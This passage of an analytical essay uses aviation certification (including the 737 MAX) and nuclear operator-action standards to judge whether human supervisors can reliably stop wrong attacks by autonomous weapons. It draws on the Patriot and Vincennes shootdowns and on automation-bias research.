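The aircraft maker Cessna objected that the criteria were highly subjective and that different offices would interpret them differently. The FAA replied that having no criteria caused more disagreement, and that the methods would be refined with experience. The Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, wanted designs that keep the crew involved in flying, because pilots who only monitor a system may notice failures later and intervene more slowly. The FAA declined to require this for every system, since the extra tasks might overload the crew, but it agreed that pilots must be able to understand the situation, detect failures and see in time whether to intervene. The union's concern also applies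 to a weapon's supervisor who only watches for mistakes.

The alerting rule, 25.1322, divides alerts by urgency. A warning requires an immediate response, a caution requires a later one, and an advisory may require none. Warnings and cautions must get the crew's attention in time through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing. Designers must also limit false and nuisance alerts, because a crew that has heard many of them may deliberately ignore a real one.

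In 2013, an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 approached San Francisco too low and too slowly, and its low-speed alert came about 11 seconds before the plane hit the sea wall, too late to be effective. After that accident, Haworth, Feary and Mumaw proposed in *Response Timing*, a 2019 NASA paper, calculating how early an alert must come by adding up every delay: the time the crew needs to notice the alert and carry out the procedure, the time the engines need to build up thrust, and the time the aircraft needs to stop sinking. If the total exceeds the time available, even a clear alert comes too late.

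Haworth and colleagues recommended measuring crews' reaction times and designing for the 95th percentile, because roughly half of crews would be slower than the average. If crews took 6 seconds on average but one in twenty took more than 15, the designer would have to allow 15 seconds. They also questioned using any preset delay whose origin and rationale nobody had explained.

### How manufacturers show compliance

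Manufacturers combine analysis with trials, and the analysis can begin before a complete cockpit exists. *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), a guide from the trade body General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), describes one method. A team of human-factors specialists, pilots, system designers and safety engineers breaks the crew's work into tasks and asks how pilots could get each one wrong. The team rates how bad the result of each error would be without safeguards, identifies safeguards, such as a cover over a switch, and then rates the result again with them in place.

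This can reveal errors too rare to turn up in a few simulator sessions. It also avoids the risk that preparing pilots for a test of a particular error will hint at what is coming, in which case they may behave differently. But a team can only list the errors it thinks of, and GAMA accepts that manufacturers may still need simulator or flight tests with several pilots to check the list.

During development, manufacturers evaluate anything from a partial mock-up to a complete cockpit, generally without an official present. A formal test requires equipment that conforms to the final design, but it can take place in a laboratory or simulator as well as in the air. Scenario-based trials are the most useful for judging how crews respond. For example, a crew flies an ordinary approach, and something goes wrong that the pilots have not been told to expect.

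The choice of pilots can decide the result of a human factors test. GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) describes working airline pilots as the closest match to the eventual users. It recommends that manufacturers include some pilots with little more than the minimum flying hours, some with more than 3,000, and, where practical, pilots from two or three regions or language backgrounds. Test pilots who helped develop the design or plan the scenarios should not be subjects. Subjects need enough training on the equipment that poor preparation cannot explain their mistakes, but training that dwells on one alert would lead them to anticipate it.

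For certification tests, GAMA recommends three to five crews, including the authority's own, in line with EASA's guidance. That is far too few to measure a rare failure. Even if crews failed 45 per cent of the time, all five would succeed in about one set of trials in twenty. The trials are better suited to finding design faults. If one crew in five misreads a display, engineers have good reason to change it, whatever the true rate is. But the safety case in the example of the rolling airliner depended on only one crew in a thousand failing, and five successes are far from enough to prove a rate that low.

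### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, was a new version of an airliner from the 1960s. Its larger engines changed how it handled when the nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor was wrong, MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight. If the pilots corrected this with the electric trim switches, MCAS could start again five seconds later.

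Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as major, according to a September 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Boeing based this rating on the assumption that pilots would readily recognise the movement, pull back on the control column and trim the aircraft level again. If the movement persisted, they would follow a memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser and cut off power to its motor. The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that the assumed response time was four seconds.

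The House committee also found that Boeing had evidence against this figure. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. The NTSB found that Boeing's later simulator tests reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the sensor fault that would cause it. These tests were too easy because the pilots never faced the other alerts that such a fault sets off.

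Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, shortly after leaving Jakarta, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, shortly after leaving Addis Ababa. All 346 people on the two aircraft died. On both flights, a false sensor reading triggered a stall warning, which shook the captain's control column, and made the two pilots' speed and altitude displays disagree. MCAS then began to push the nose down. The Lion Air captain countered it more than 20 times but did not cut power to the motor that moves the stabiliser. The Ethiopian crew did cut the power, but they could not move the stabiliser by hand at that speed and later turned the power back on.

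The NTSB concluded that the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed, and that Boeing had not properly considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect a crew. It recommended that the FAA develop robust methods for validating assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to serious failures.

A second investigation, the Joint Authorities Technical Review by experts from the FAA, NASA and foreign aviation authorities, examined where the four-second figure came from. GAMA's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations and their Impact on Human Factors* (2023) summarises its findings. Under FAA guidance for test flights, test pilots were to wait one second for recognition and then one to three seconds for reaction before correcting a deliberate malfunction. Manufacturers appeared to have turned this into a design assumption that any pilot would respond correctly within four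 seconds. But unlike an airline pilot on a routine flight, a test pilot knows which malfunction is coming and how to correct it.

The reviewers found no studies that supported the FAA's times. In several FAA studies, private and other general aviation pilots took longer than those times to recognise and respond to malfunctions, often many seconds and sometimes minutes. A NASA study of working airline pilots, who may be more practised, also found times substantially longer than those in the guidance, even for events the pilots expected. Manufacturers had to justify a recognition time only if they assumed less than one second.

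Boeing deserves some blame for the disaster because it kept its four-second assumption about pilot response after its own pilot had failed to meet it. But the review suggests that other manufacturers were using the same figure, so a more candid company might also have passed certification with a poor one. Software testing alone would not have caught the problem, because MCAS responded to the false reading as its designers had specified. It could pass verification even though the requirements were wrong for real crews. The newer cockpit rule, 25.1302, did not apply to the aircraft's US certificate because Boeing had applied for approval in 2012, before the rule took effect.

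### Reforms since the accidents

Boeing's redesign made the aircraft less dependent on a quick response from the pilots. MCAS now compares two sensors, acts only once per event and cannot push the nose down harder than they can counter with the control column. The FAA allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020.

A month later Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Section 119 bars the FAA from approving a new or amended airliner design unless the applicant has accounted for realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond when something goes wrong. Those assumptions must be based on test data, analysis or another technical method and reflect the scientific consensus among human-factors experts.

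However, the ban has no fixed starting date, because it begins the day after the FAA issues regulations to implement the recommendations of an expert review. The Act lets the agency's head decide which regulations are necessary. The science also needed work. In February 2021 the FAA was just starting to review the literature on pilots' response times to alerts, according to *FAA Human Factors and Systems Safety Activities* (Abbott, 2021), a briefing by the agency's chief adviser on cockpit human factors.

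Other sections of the Act deal with weaknesses that the MAX exposed. Under section 115, any new FAA rules on changes to existing airliners must require a safety assessment of each significant change, and the assessment must use realistic response times. Section 128 required the FAA to make manufacturers use pilots with varying levels of experience, from airlines that expect to fly the aircraft, in their operational evaluations.

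GAMA's working group made 15 recommendations in 2023. It wanted the industry to develop methods for recording and validating assumptions about crews, and for demonstrating realistic response times with representative pilots in representative conditions, including the effect of surprise. The joint review's members wanted the FAA to develop tools for evaluating human factors, but GAMA pointed out that the agency approves an applicant's data and not its analytical technique, and argued that industry should write the methods. Manufacturers know their own cockpits best, but they gain from lenient assumptions, so letting them write the methods works only if the regulator examines the data closely. GAMA's later guides on error analysis and the choice of pilots are voluntary.

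The agencies have updated their rules and guidance unevenly. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised section 25.1309 from September 2024, mainly to address faults that remain hidden until a second one occurs. The accompanying guidance responds to Congress's demand for clearer documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times to them. Under this guidance, manufacturers should consider response time and justify their assumptions, but they may still count on pilots to perform a recognisable, manageable action.

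EASA published a memorandum in 2022 on human factors in the assessments that assign severity classes. EASA's current guidance on 25.1302 contains the target of three to five crews. The FAA's circular on that rule dates from 2013 and was still included in September 2025 in *Human Factors in Aircraft Certification Service (AIR)*, the FAA's list of its guidance. The list is not fully reliable, since it also included the 25.1309 circular that the FAA had cancelled a year earlier.

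### Control as a claim about a particular action

In aviation, a manufacturer that claims the pilot can control a failure has to specify the action, the indication that prompts it, the pilot's training and experience, and the time available. It then needs evidence, if necessary from trials with pilots like those who will fly the aircraft. Boeing had specified an action that could work and allowed pilots four seconds to take it. But it had tested its own pilots without the confusing alerts, and it kept the four-second figure despite the one result that should have changed it. Under the Act's standard, a manufacturer could no longer defend that figure by citing guidance written for test pilots. It would have to show that ordinary airline crews, taken by surprise, respond that quickly.

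## How nuclear regulation decides which operator actions count

Nuclear regulators also allow a safety analysis to rely on operator actions. For each action credited in this way, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wants evidence that it is "both feasible and reliable" in the time available, and that it will stay so for as long as the analysis depends on it. For example, closing a valve by hand in a room full of steam is not feasible, while pressing a switch is feasible but not reliable if one crew in five overlooks it.

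The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering* (2016), a chapter of the plan its staff use to review applications, sets out a method for evaluating operator actions in Attachment A. Applicants may use a different method if they show that it also satisfies the regulations. The attachment covers actions that the accident analysis relies on, actions that would back up a digital protection system if its software failed, and actions that matter most in the plant's risk analysis. The NRC looks more closely at actions the crew must take sooner, but it has not set a time beyond which actions are exempt from evaluation.

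### Time available and time required

The NRC's *Item B-17* describes one such action, required at some American reactors in 1978. If a pipe broke and the reactor lost cooling water, pumps injected fresh water from a tank. Before the tank ran out, operators had to switch the pumps to the water that had spilled and collected inside the building. The size of the break determined how much time they had.

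The time available comes from an analysis of the plant. Suppose an alarm sounds when 560 cubic metres of usable water remain. After a large break the pumps draw 2,800 cubic metres an hour, so the crew has 12 minutes. After a small break they draw 350, and the crew has 96 minutes.

The time required comes from an analysis of the task. Specialists split the action into small steps, including mental ones such as working out what has happened, and estimate each. For the switchover, the invented figures might be:

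| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Notice and acknowledge the alarm | 1 |
| Find the right procedure | 1 |
| Confirm that enough water has collected | 1 |
| Open and close the valves | 3 |
| Check that water is flowing | 1 |
| Total | 7 |

The estimates may come from interviews, operating experience, mock-ups, computer models of human behaviour or panels of experts. The NRC warns that expert judgement is prone to bias and that its uncertainty is hard to quantify. Applicants may assume only the alarms, displays and equipment that would still work in the accident, and only the smallest crew that the plant's operating rules allow. If the action needs more people, the estimate must include the time to call them in. Boeing's four-second figure for pilots, by contrast, came from guidance for test flights.

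After a large break, the crew has 12 minutes to complete an action that takes 7, which leaves a margin of 5 minutes. One approach the NRC accepts is to set the required margin at the longest time the crew would need to recover from any single credible error. If that error is opening the wrong valve, and the crew needs 3 minutes to notice and correct it, the total is 10 minutes and the action passes. It still gets a closer review, as does any action with a margin under 30 minutes.

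### From estimate to trial

People who did not make the estimates then check them. Operators, engineers and human-factors specialists might talk through the action at a table, walk through it at a mock-up or try it on a partial simulator. When the margin is as thin as in the example, the NRC expects the check to use at least two methods. It recommends this preliminary check for new designs and complex modifications, because a failure in the final trial would force changes when the design is nearly finished.

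The final trial runs in real time on a simulator that reproduces the plant's control room. At an existing plant, every crew takes part, and the operators must hold current licences for that reactor. For a new design that nobody is yet licensed to run, the applicant may use people who hold or have held a licence for the same general type. If part of the action happens outside the control room, crews perform it on the real equipment or an accurate copy, and the trial accounts for travel, poor lighting and harsh conditions.

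The results must meet two time criteria. The crews' average time must not exceed the estimated time required, and each crew's time plus the margin must be less than the time available. In the example, the average must be 7 minutes or less and every crew must finish in under 9. Suppose six crews take 5, 6, 6, 7, 7 and 10 minutes. Their average of about 6.8 minutes meets the first criterion, but the slowest crew fails the second because 10 plus 3 is more than 12. The applicant would have to make a change, perhaps an earlier alarm, and then repeat the analysis and trials. If no manual approach works, the NRC says the applicant should consider automation.

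After approval, the plant's owner must keep track of whether operators can still perform the action, because a new display, a rewritten procedure or a lack of practice can slow crews down. The owner need not repeat the full trial, but must protect the relevant procedure steps from accidental changes and teach designers which human actions depend on their equipment. Problems that operators find must reach the design organisation through a formal channel.

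### When an action must be automatic

In 1978 the NRC began to develop a time criterion for operator actions, which would also determine when a plant needed automatic equipment instead. The American Nuclear Society (ANS), a professional body that writes standards, published such criteria as ANSI/ANS-58.8. The 1984 edition, *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions*, contained time tests that an action had to pass before a safety analysis could take credit for it. If an action failed these tests, the designer had to provide automatic protection or redesign the system.

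The ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), the next edition, defined these times as minimums that the plant's design had to provide, not as predictions of how fast a crew would be. If the standard required 10 minutes for an action and the plant's physics left only 6, the designer could not credit the operators with the action, even if a well-practised crew had done it in 3. The designer could still avoid automation by giving the operators more time, for example with a larger tank. Some licensing analyses are simpler and stricter, and assume that operators do nothing in the first 30 minutes.

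An applicant cannot argue away a fixed minimum with one impressive demonstration, but the minimum can go out of date. The NRC accepts the standard's way of breaking down a task, but cautions that the times were validated on analogue controls and may be wrong for digital ones. The ANS's current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to identify, calculate, validate and track the time limits for manual actions. The ANS reaffirmed it in October 2024.

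Some new designs may need no credited actions. In March 2026 the NRC finalised Part 53, a separate set of rules for advanced reactors (Nuclear News, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, 2026). Under these rules, an applicant can base the number of licensed operators on an analysis of the plant (K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). The rules also create a less individual form of licence for operators of "self-reliant mitigation facilities", plants that can limit the consequences of an accident without human help. More changes may follow. In July the NRC proposed a 553-page rewrite of its older licensing rules, and it hoped to have a final version ready for its commissioners around the turn of the year (Power Magazine, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*).

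### Testing the whole control room

A crew that can manage each action separately may still fail when several problems occur at once. The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711, 2012) therefore covers the whole process of designing for operators, which it divides into twelve elements.

| Stage | Elements |
|---|---|
| Planning and analysis | Programme management; review of operating experience; deciding which functions go to people and which to machines; task analysis; staffing and qualifications; treatment of important human actions |
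| Design | Displays and controls; procedures; training |
| Verification and validation | Checks and trials of the finished design |
| Implementation and operation | Checking that the plant matches the tested design; monitoring human performance |

The main trial is called integrated system validation. Crews run the simulated plant through whole accidents, using the final displays, procedures and staffing, while a team that had no part in the design watches and measures the results.

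The scenarios have to include the important human actions, failed instruments, heavy workloads and sudden changes from quiet to busy. Some should go beyond what the procedures spell out. In one of the NRC's examples, a tube bursts in a steam generator, where hot water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water. Radiation in the steam would normally reveal the leak, but the radiation monitors have failed. The crew sees only slight changes in pressure and water level, which could have other causes. The NRC tells applicants not to fill the test with textbook accidents or scenarios they expect to go well.

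As in aviation, the participants must resemble the eventual users. They cannot be designers or have special practice on the test scenarios. The NRC also rules out people who took part in earlier evaluations and crews chosen for their good performance. Each crew gets a similar range of scenarios in varied order, and the testers follow a script to avoid giving hints. A pilot study with different participants checks the test.

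Some measurements determine whether the design passes, such as whether the crew completed an action in time. Others help explain the result, such as questionnaires about workload or about what the crew believed was happening. The applicant must classify each measurement in advance and give a criterion for it. The criterion can come from an engineering requirement, an existing system that everyone accepts, the record of many earlier systems, or expert judgement. Before the NRC accepts the design, the applicant must fix any problem that made it fail.

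There is debate about how strict the pass mark should be. In *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2017), a workshop collection from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, T. Elsner argues that every crew must meet every performance criterion because, if the criteria describe safe operation, a single failure is evidence of unsafe operation even when the average is good. Elsner would redesign only the part of the system that the failed scenario represented. Elsner is more doubtful about pass marks for awareness or workload, because nobody knows what score is too low if the crew still does the job.

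### What a simulator trial can miss

According to *Integrated System Validation* (1997), a study for the NRC by O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, a successful trial supports a prediction about real accidents only if it meets four conditions. The simulator, crews and events must represent the real plant, the measurements must capture the performance that matters, the way the test is run must not distort the results, and the data must be strong enough to support the conclusion.

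Boring and Lau (2015), in *Verification and Validation of Digitally Upgraded Control Rooms*, a report for the US Department of Energy, write that data are often the weak point in validating control rooms. Operators are busy, so few crews are available and each can run only a few scenarios, but simulator studies typically need more than ten data points per condition to detect even a medium-sized difference. A reactor also has so many parts that the possible combinations of faults are practically endless, and no formal method shows what share of them a set of scenarios covers. For events as extreme as the 2011 Fukushima disaster, engineers may not know whether the simulator behaves like the plant.

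The scenarios and ratings also depend on experts whose biases are hard to measure. An independent evaluation team reduces one source of bias, but the people who built a new control system often understand it best, and leaving them out can make the test worse.

Boring and Lau also object that the trial comes at the end of the design process, when changes are most expensive and engineers may be tempted to treat it as a formality. They want repeated, simpler tests from the start, with the final trial as confirmation. The NRC's preliminary check does part of this for credited actions.

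### Estimating human error

Nuclear risk analysts use human reliability analysis to estimate how often crews will fail, which the FAA considers unfeasible to do for pilots. They break a task into steps, give each step a basic probability of error, and adjust that probability for conditions such as stress or poor displays. They then combine the result with the probabilities of equipment failures.

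Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's widely used 1983 handbook for the NRC estimates the chance that a control-room crew will fail to diagnose a single abnormal event within a given time of a clear signal. The central estimate is 0.1 after 10 minutes, 0.01 after 20 and 0.001 after 30. Each has an uncertainty factor of 10, so the 30-minute figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.01.

If an event that needs this diagnosis happens once in 1,000 years of reactor operation, the central estimate gives one undiagnosed event in a million years, with a range from one in 100,000 years to one in ten million. The result also depends on whether the analyst uses the central estimate or the average. Under the lognormal distribution the handbook assumes for the uncertainty, the average is about 2.7 times the central estimate because the high values pull it up.

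These figures rest largely on expert judgement, and simulator trials cannot replace it. Demonstrating a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence would take about 3,000 independent trials without a failure, and a plant may have only six crews. But rough estimates can still guide design. The handbook's range of failure probabilities for 10 minutes runs from 1 in 100 to certain failure and barely overlaps the range for 30 minutes, so designers have good reason to give the crew another 20 minutes, even if nobody knows the exact benefit. The NRC also expects applicants to use the simulator trial to check the assumptions behind the estimates, such as how crews make a diagnosis, before they complete the risk analysis.

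### When the displays are wrong

Both the estimates and the trials depend on what operators can see. The NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (December 2025) examines what happens when digital equipment loses function, whether slightly or completely. It draws on experiments, operating experience and an analysis of a digital system that controls the water supply to steam generators. The work began as a 2010 report, and the resulting guidance has been in use since 2020.

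The study finds that such faults are "not uncommon" and can shut down a reactor or make equipment behave unexpectedly. Faulty sensors can mislead operators about the state of the plant. When automation fails, the crew may suddenly have to do its work by hand, which adds to their workload and changes how they divide tasks. Communication delays can make an operator's control unstable, much as someone adjusting a slow shower tap keeps turning it too far.

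A digital control room also puts more software between the operators and the machinery, so when the software is wrong, they must notice the error before they can move to a backup. In the switchover example, a level sensor that sticks at "half full" would never set off the alarm, so the crew would not know when to start, even though it might be able to do the job in 7 minutes. The study leaves out sabotage and cyberattacks, which makes it less useful for weapons, whose communications an enemy will try to jam.

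### Automatic protection and human approval

Some actions that protect a reactor happen automatically, without an operator's approval. A protection system compares readings such as power, pressure and coolant flow with fixed limits. If enough readings cross their limits, the system drops the control rods into the core and stops the chain reaction within seconds. NRC regulations require automatic protection of this kind, and the 1994 ANS standard covered operator actions in events that have already caused an automatic shutdown.

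American rules also incorporate IEEE 603, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that requires a protective action to run to completion once it has started. Operators must then take a deliberate step to return the system to normal. The completion requirement prevents a flickering signal from leaving a valve half open or switching a pump on and off. Operators can start the protective action themselves if they see trouble first, and the standard does not forbid deliberate intervention.

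That freedom can also make an accident worse. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the reactor shut down automatically and emergency pumps began to inject water. A valve had stuck open and was letting coolant escape, but because of misleading instruments, the operators believed the system held too much water. They cut back the pumps, and part of the core melted. A rule about completing protective actions offers limited help when operators deliberately intervene because they misunderstand the plant's condition, so displays, procedures and training need a lot of attention.

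People still control the reactor. Engineers choose the automatic protection system's limits and test it. Operators monitor it, can shut the plant down early, and manage what happens afterwards. If the system had to wait for someone to press "approve", that person's delays and mistakes would add new ways for it to fail. The system would rank close to full autonomy on Noel Sharkey's scale of human control over weapons, yet it strengthens people's control over the reactor's effects.

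The same reason does not justify letting a weapon act without approval, because a reactor's automatic action leads towards a safe state, whereas the loitering munition's automatic action is an attack. An unnecessary reactor shutdown mostly means lost electricity generation. If the munition waits for approval, it keeps circling, and the usual consequence is a missed tank. The closest equivalent to reactor protection would be a function that aborts the dive, without waiting for the supervisor to agree, when the video link fails or the target leaves the permitted area.

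## Testing a weapon's supervisor by the operator-action standard

Under the nuclear standard, a safety analysis could count on the munition's supervisor only if aborting a wrong attack were feasible and reliable in the time available. If the recogniser nominates a tractor, the supervisor has to notice the nomination, look at the picture, decide that the target is wrong and send the abort command before the munition hits. Whether a person can do this depends on a few times and rates. The munition figures below are purely illustrative.

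### One munition and twenty seconds

The munition strikes a target 20 seconds after nominating it. The supervisor needs 3 seconds to notice, 10 to assess, 5 to decide and 2 to act, for a total of 20. This leaves no margin, even under the generous assumption that an abort works until the instant of impact.

A nuclear reviewer would want enough extra time to recover from a single credible error. If the supervisor first looks at the wrong video feed and loses 5 seconds, the abort comes 5 seconds after the explosion. If 20 seconds is only the average time an abort takes, roughly half of all aborts come too late even without a mistake.

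The reviewer would also let the analysis rely only on equipment that still works during the accident, so it could not count on the supervisor while an enemy jams the video link.

For reliability, the relevant figure is the share of wrong nominations that supervisors actually stop, and only trials with realistic pictures could supply it.

### Ten munitions at once

Autonomous weapons are attractive partly because one person can watch several. Suppose a supervisor has ten munitions and each nominates a target every two minutes. A nomination then arrives every 12 seconds on average, and each takes 20 seconds to deal with.

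If the nominations arrive at even intervals and the supervisor takes them in order, the first abort is just in time. The second is 8 seconds late, the third 16 and the tenth 72. If fresh munitions replace those that strike, five nominations arrive every minute and the supervisor can answer only three, so the backlog grows without limit. A sensible supervisor would skip every second nomination and review the others in time, but then half of the attacks would go ahead without anyone looking at the target.

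Several changes would help, at a price.

| Change | Effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One munition per supervisor | No backlog, but still no margin | Ten supervisors for ten munitions |
| A 40-second window | A margin of 20 seconds with one munition; with ten, the fourth abort is already late | A vehicle moving at 36 km/h covers 400 metres before the strike and may reach cover or houses |
| Two munitions per supervisor and a 45-second window | Time to handle both even if they nominate together, with 5 seconds for an error | Five supervisors for ten munitions, and slower attacks |
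| Abort by default | A late answer means a missed target | Some real tanks escape, and jamming stops every attack |

Abort by default is the only one of these changes that makes the supervisor's slowness harmless to the tractor driver. In effect, it replaces supervision with approval of each attack. With ten munitions, about half of the nominations would lapse, and a commander who saw tanks escape would press for faster approvals. A supervisor who approved everything after 5 seconds could keep up, but the tractor driver would be no safer than before.

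Some weapons already in service leave much less time. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued 28 air defence systems. Several of the short-range ones reportedly take about six seconds in automatic mode from detecting a target to engaging it. Their crews can choose when to switch that mode on, but can hardly review individual shots.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best public evidence about real supervisors comes from Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the launch, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, as the munition does. Patriot sorted radar tracks by programmed criteria such as speed and flight path, so a learned recogniser did not cause its mistakes in 2003.

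Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The battery queried the aircraft's identification transponder and got no reply. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, killing both airmen.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry, which found a long list of contributory factors:

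- The Tornado's transponder had a fault that the aircrew did not know about.
- The battery lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal.
- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic.
- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, instead of the ones Iraq was likely to have.

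The crew members were fully trained, but the Army had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats, with little attention to false alarms. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

It is unclear how long the crew could have waited. According to the inquiry, they had about one minute to decide. John Hawley, a US Army Research Laboratory psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades and helped investigate the shootdowns for the Army, puts it at less than 10 seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). The two figures may be measured from different starting points, but a nuclear reviewer would want the difference resolved first, because a minute might be enough to query a suspicious track and 10 seconds probably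 would not.

Commanders responded by trying to give people a chance to check a target before the system fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how units stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile on the screens. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. Because the system was in automatic mode, making the launchers ready was enough to trigger a launch. With no real missile to intercept, the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot.

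An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, who could have terminated the engagement after the launch. Hawley considered the recommendation unfair and based on hindsight. The safeguard had depended on someone remembering, under time pressure, that an order to prepare would also trigger a launch.

American Patriot units made 11 engagements in that campaign, and two of them, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, still judged the missile defence a substantial success because none of the nine attacking missiles did any damage. It also pointed out that the nine missiles flew among some 41,000 coalition flights, more than 4,000 for every missile. Patriots shot down about one in 20,000 of those flights. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even a very low rate of misclassification can make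 a sizeable share of the alarms false. A munition that searches farmland with a thousand tractors for every tank would have the same problem.

Tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. According to Hawley, the Army assumed that operators would compensate for these errors and never tested the assumption. In nuclear terms, it had credited an operator action without evidence. The Army's training may have made that action less likely. Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to follow other air traffic had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

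After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This gave people firm control, but there is often too little time to ask permission before a ballistic missile arrives. Hawley writes that the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight, and that luckily no more missiles came.

### The USS Vincennes

Despite what Patriot might suggest, a person who makes every decision can still get one wrong. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, on its captain's orders, shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board.

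The airliner appeared on the Vincennes's radar at 10:47 and the captain decided at 10:51, so the crew had four minutes, twelve times as long as the munition's supervisor. They were also fighting Iranian gunboats. A year earlier, an Iraqi aircraft had hit another American ship, the Stark, and killed 37 sailors. The Navy then gave captains more freedom to fire first. The Vincennes crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards them, although it was climbing.

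The ship's Aegis combat system caused part of the confusion by automatically changing the airliner's track number and giving the old number to a Navy aircraft landing on a carrier far away. But Aegis displayed the airliner's climb correctly, and a senior officer who could have checked did not. The captain of a nearby frigate, the Sides, had access to the same radar data and held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter.

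Accounts differ on how much Aegis got right. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The Pentagon's 1988 investigation, which Bode and Watts quote, is the better authority on this point, and it found that Aegis could not determine aircraft types and left that to human judgement. Either way, the crew had correct information about the airliner's climb and did not use it, and the investigators thought that stress had probably contributed significantly.

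The two cases call for different remedies. A Patriot crew needed more reason to doubt the computer, while the Vincennes crew would have done better to trust the altitude on the display. Telling supervisors to be more sceptical would help with the Patriot problem but could worsen the Vincennes one.

### Experiments on automation bias

Accidents show that supervisors can fail, but not how often. Experiments can measure this, at least in principle. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave a target identification task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each cadet identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. A cadet who gives up a correct answer because the algorithm gives a wrong one shows automation bias, while one who ignores an algorithm's good advice shows the opposite error, algorithm aversion.

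Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries, of similar age and education, who had done the same experiment earlier. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. The researchers suggest that military education and familiarity with AI may account for this, but accept that they cannot prove it. West Point also selects its students, and only 236 of the 529 cadets invited volunteered to take part. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, so it could not reproduce a long, dull watch or the fear of attack. Above all, a regulator would need to know how often trained supervisors miss a wrong target, and doing better than the public is a modest standard.

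Research outside the armed forces gives some support to the idea that expertise reduces automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that did not find the bias used experts on tasks suited to their work, and the studies that did find it in experts doing tasks like their real work found much weaker evidence of it. Results from online workers with no stake in the task therefore probably exaggerate how prone professionals would be to the bias.

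Patriot shows the limits of that reassurance. Its crews were professionals doing their own job, but they had learned to trust the machine. What operators are taught seems to matter at least as much as whether they are trained at all.

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people make significantly more automation-bias errors when a machine is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. To take invented figures, suppose a recogniser is wrong in 5 per cent of its nominations and the supervisor catches 80 per cent of those errors, so that 1 per cent of nominations become false engagements. An improved recogniser is wrong in only 1 per cent of its nominations, but the supervisor has come to trust it and catches just 30 per cent of its errors, so false engagements fall only to 0.7 per cent. A developer therefore cannot measure the recogniser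 and the supervisor separately and multiply the results, because the supervisor's performance depends on the recogniser's accuracy.

### The 2026 American targeting doctrine

American planners expect people to do more supervising. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures the US armed forces use to decide what to attack. Bloomberg News obtained the unpublished document, and NDTV carried the report. The doctrine says that humans currently initiate actions, and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems.

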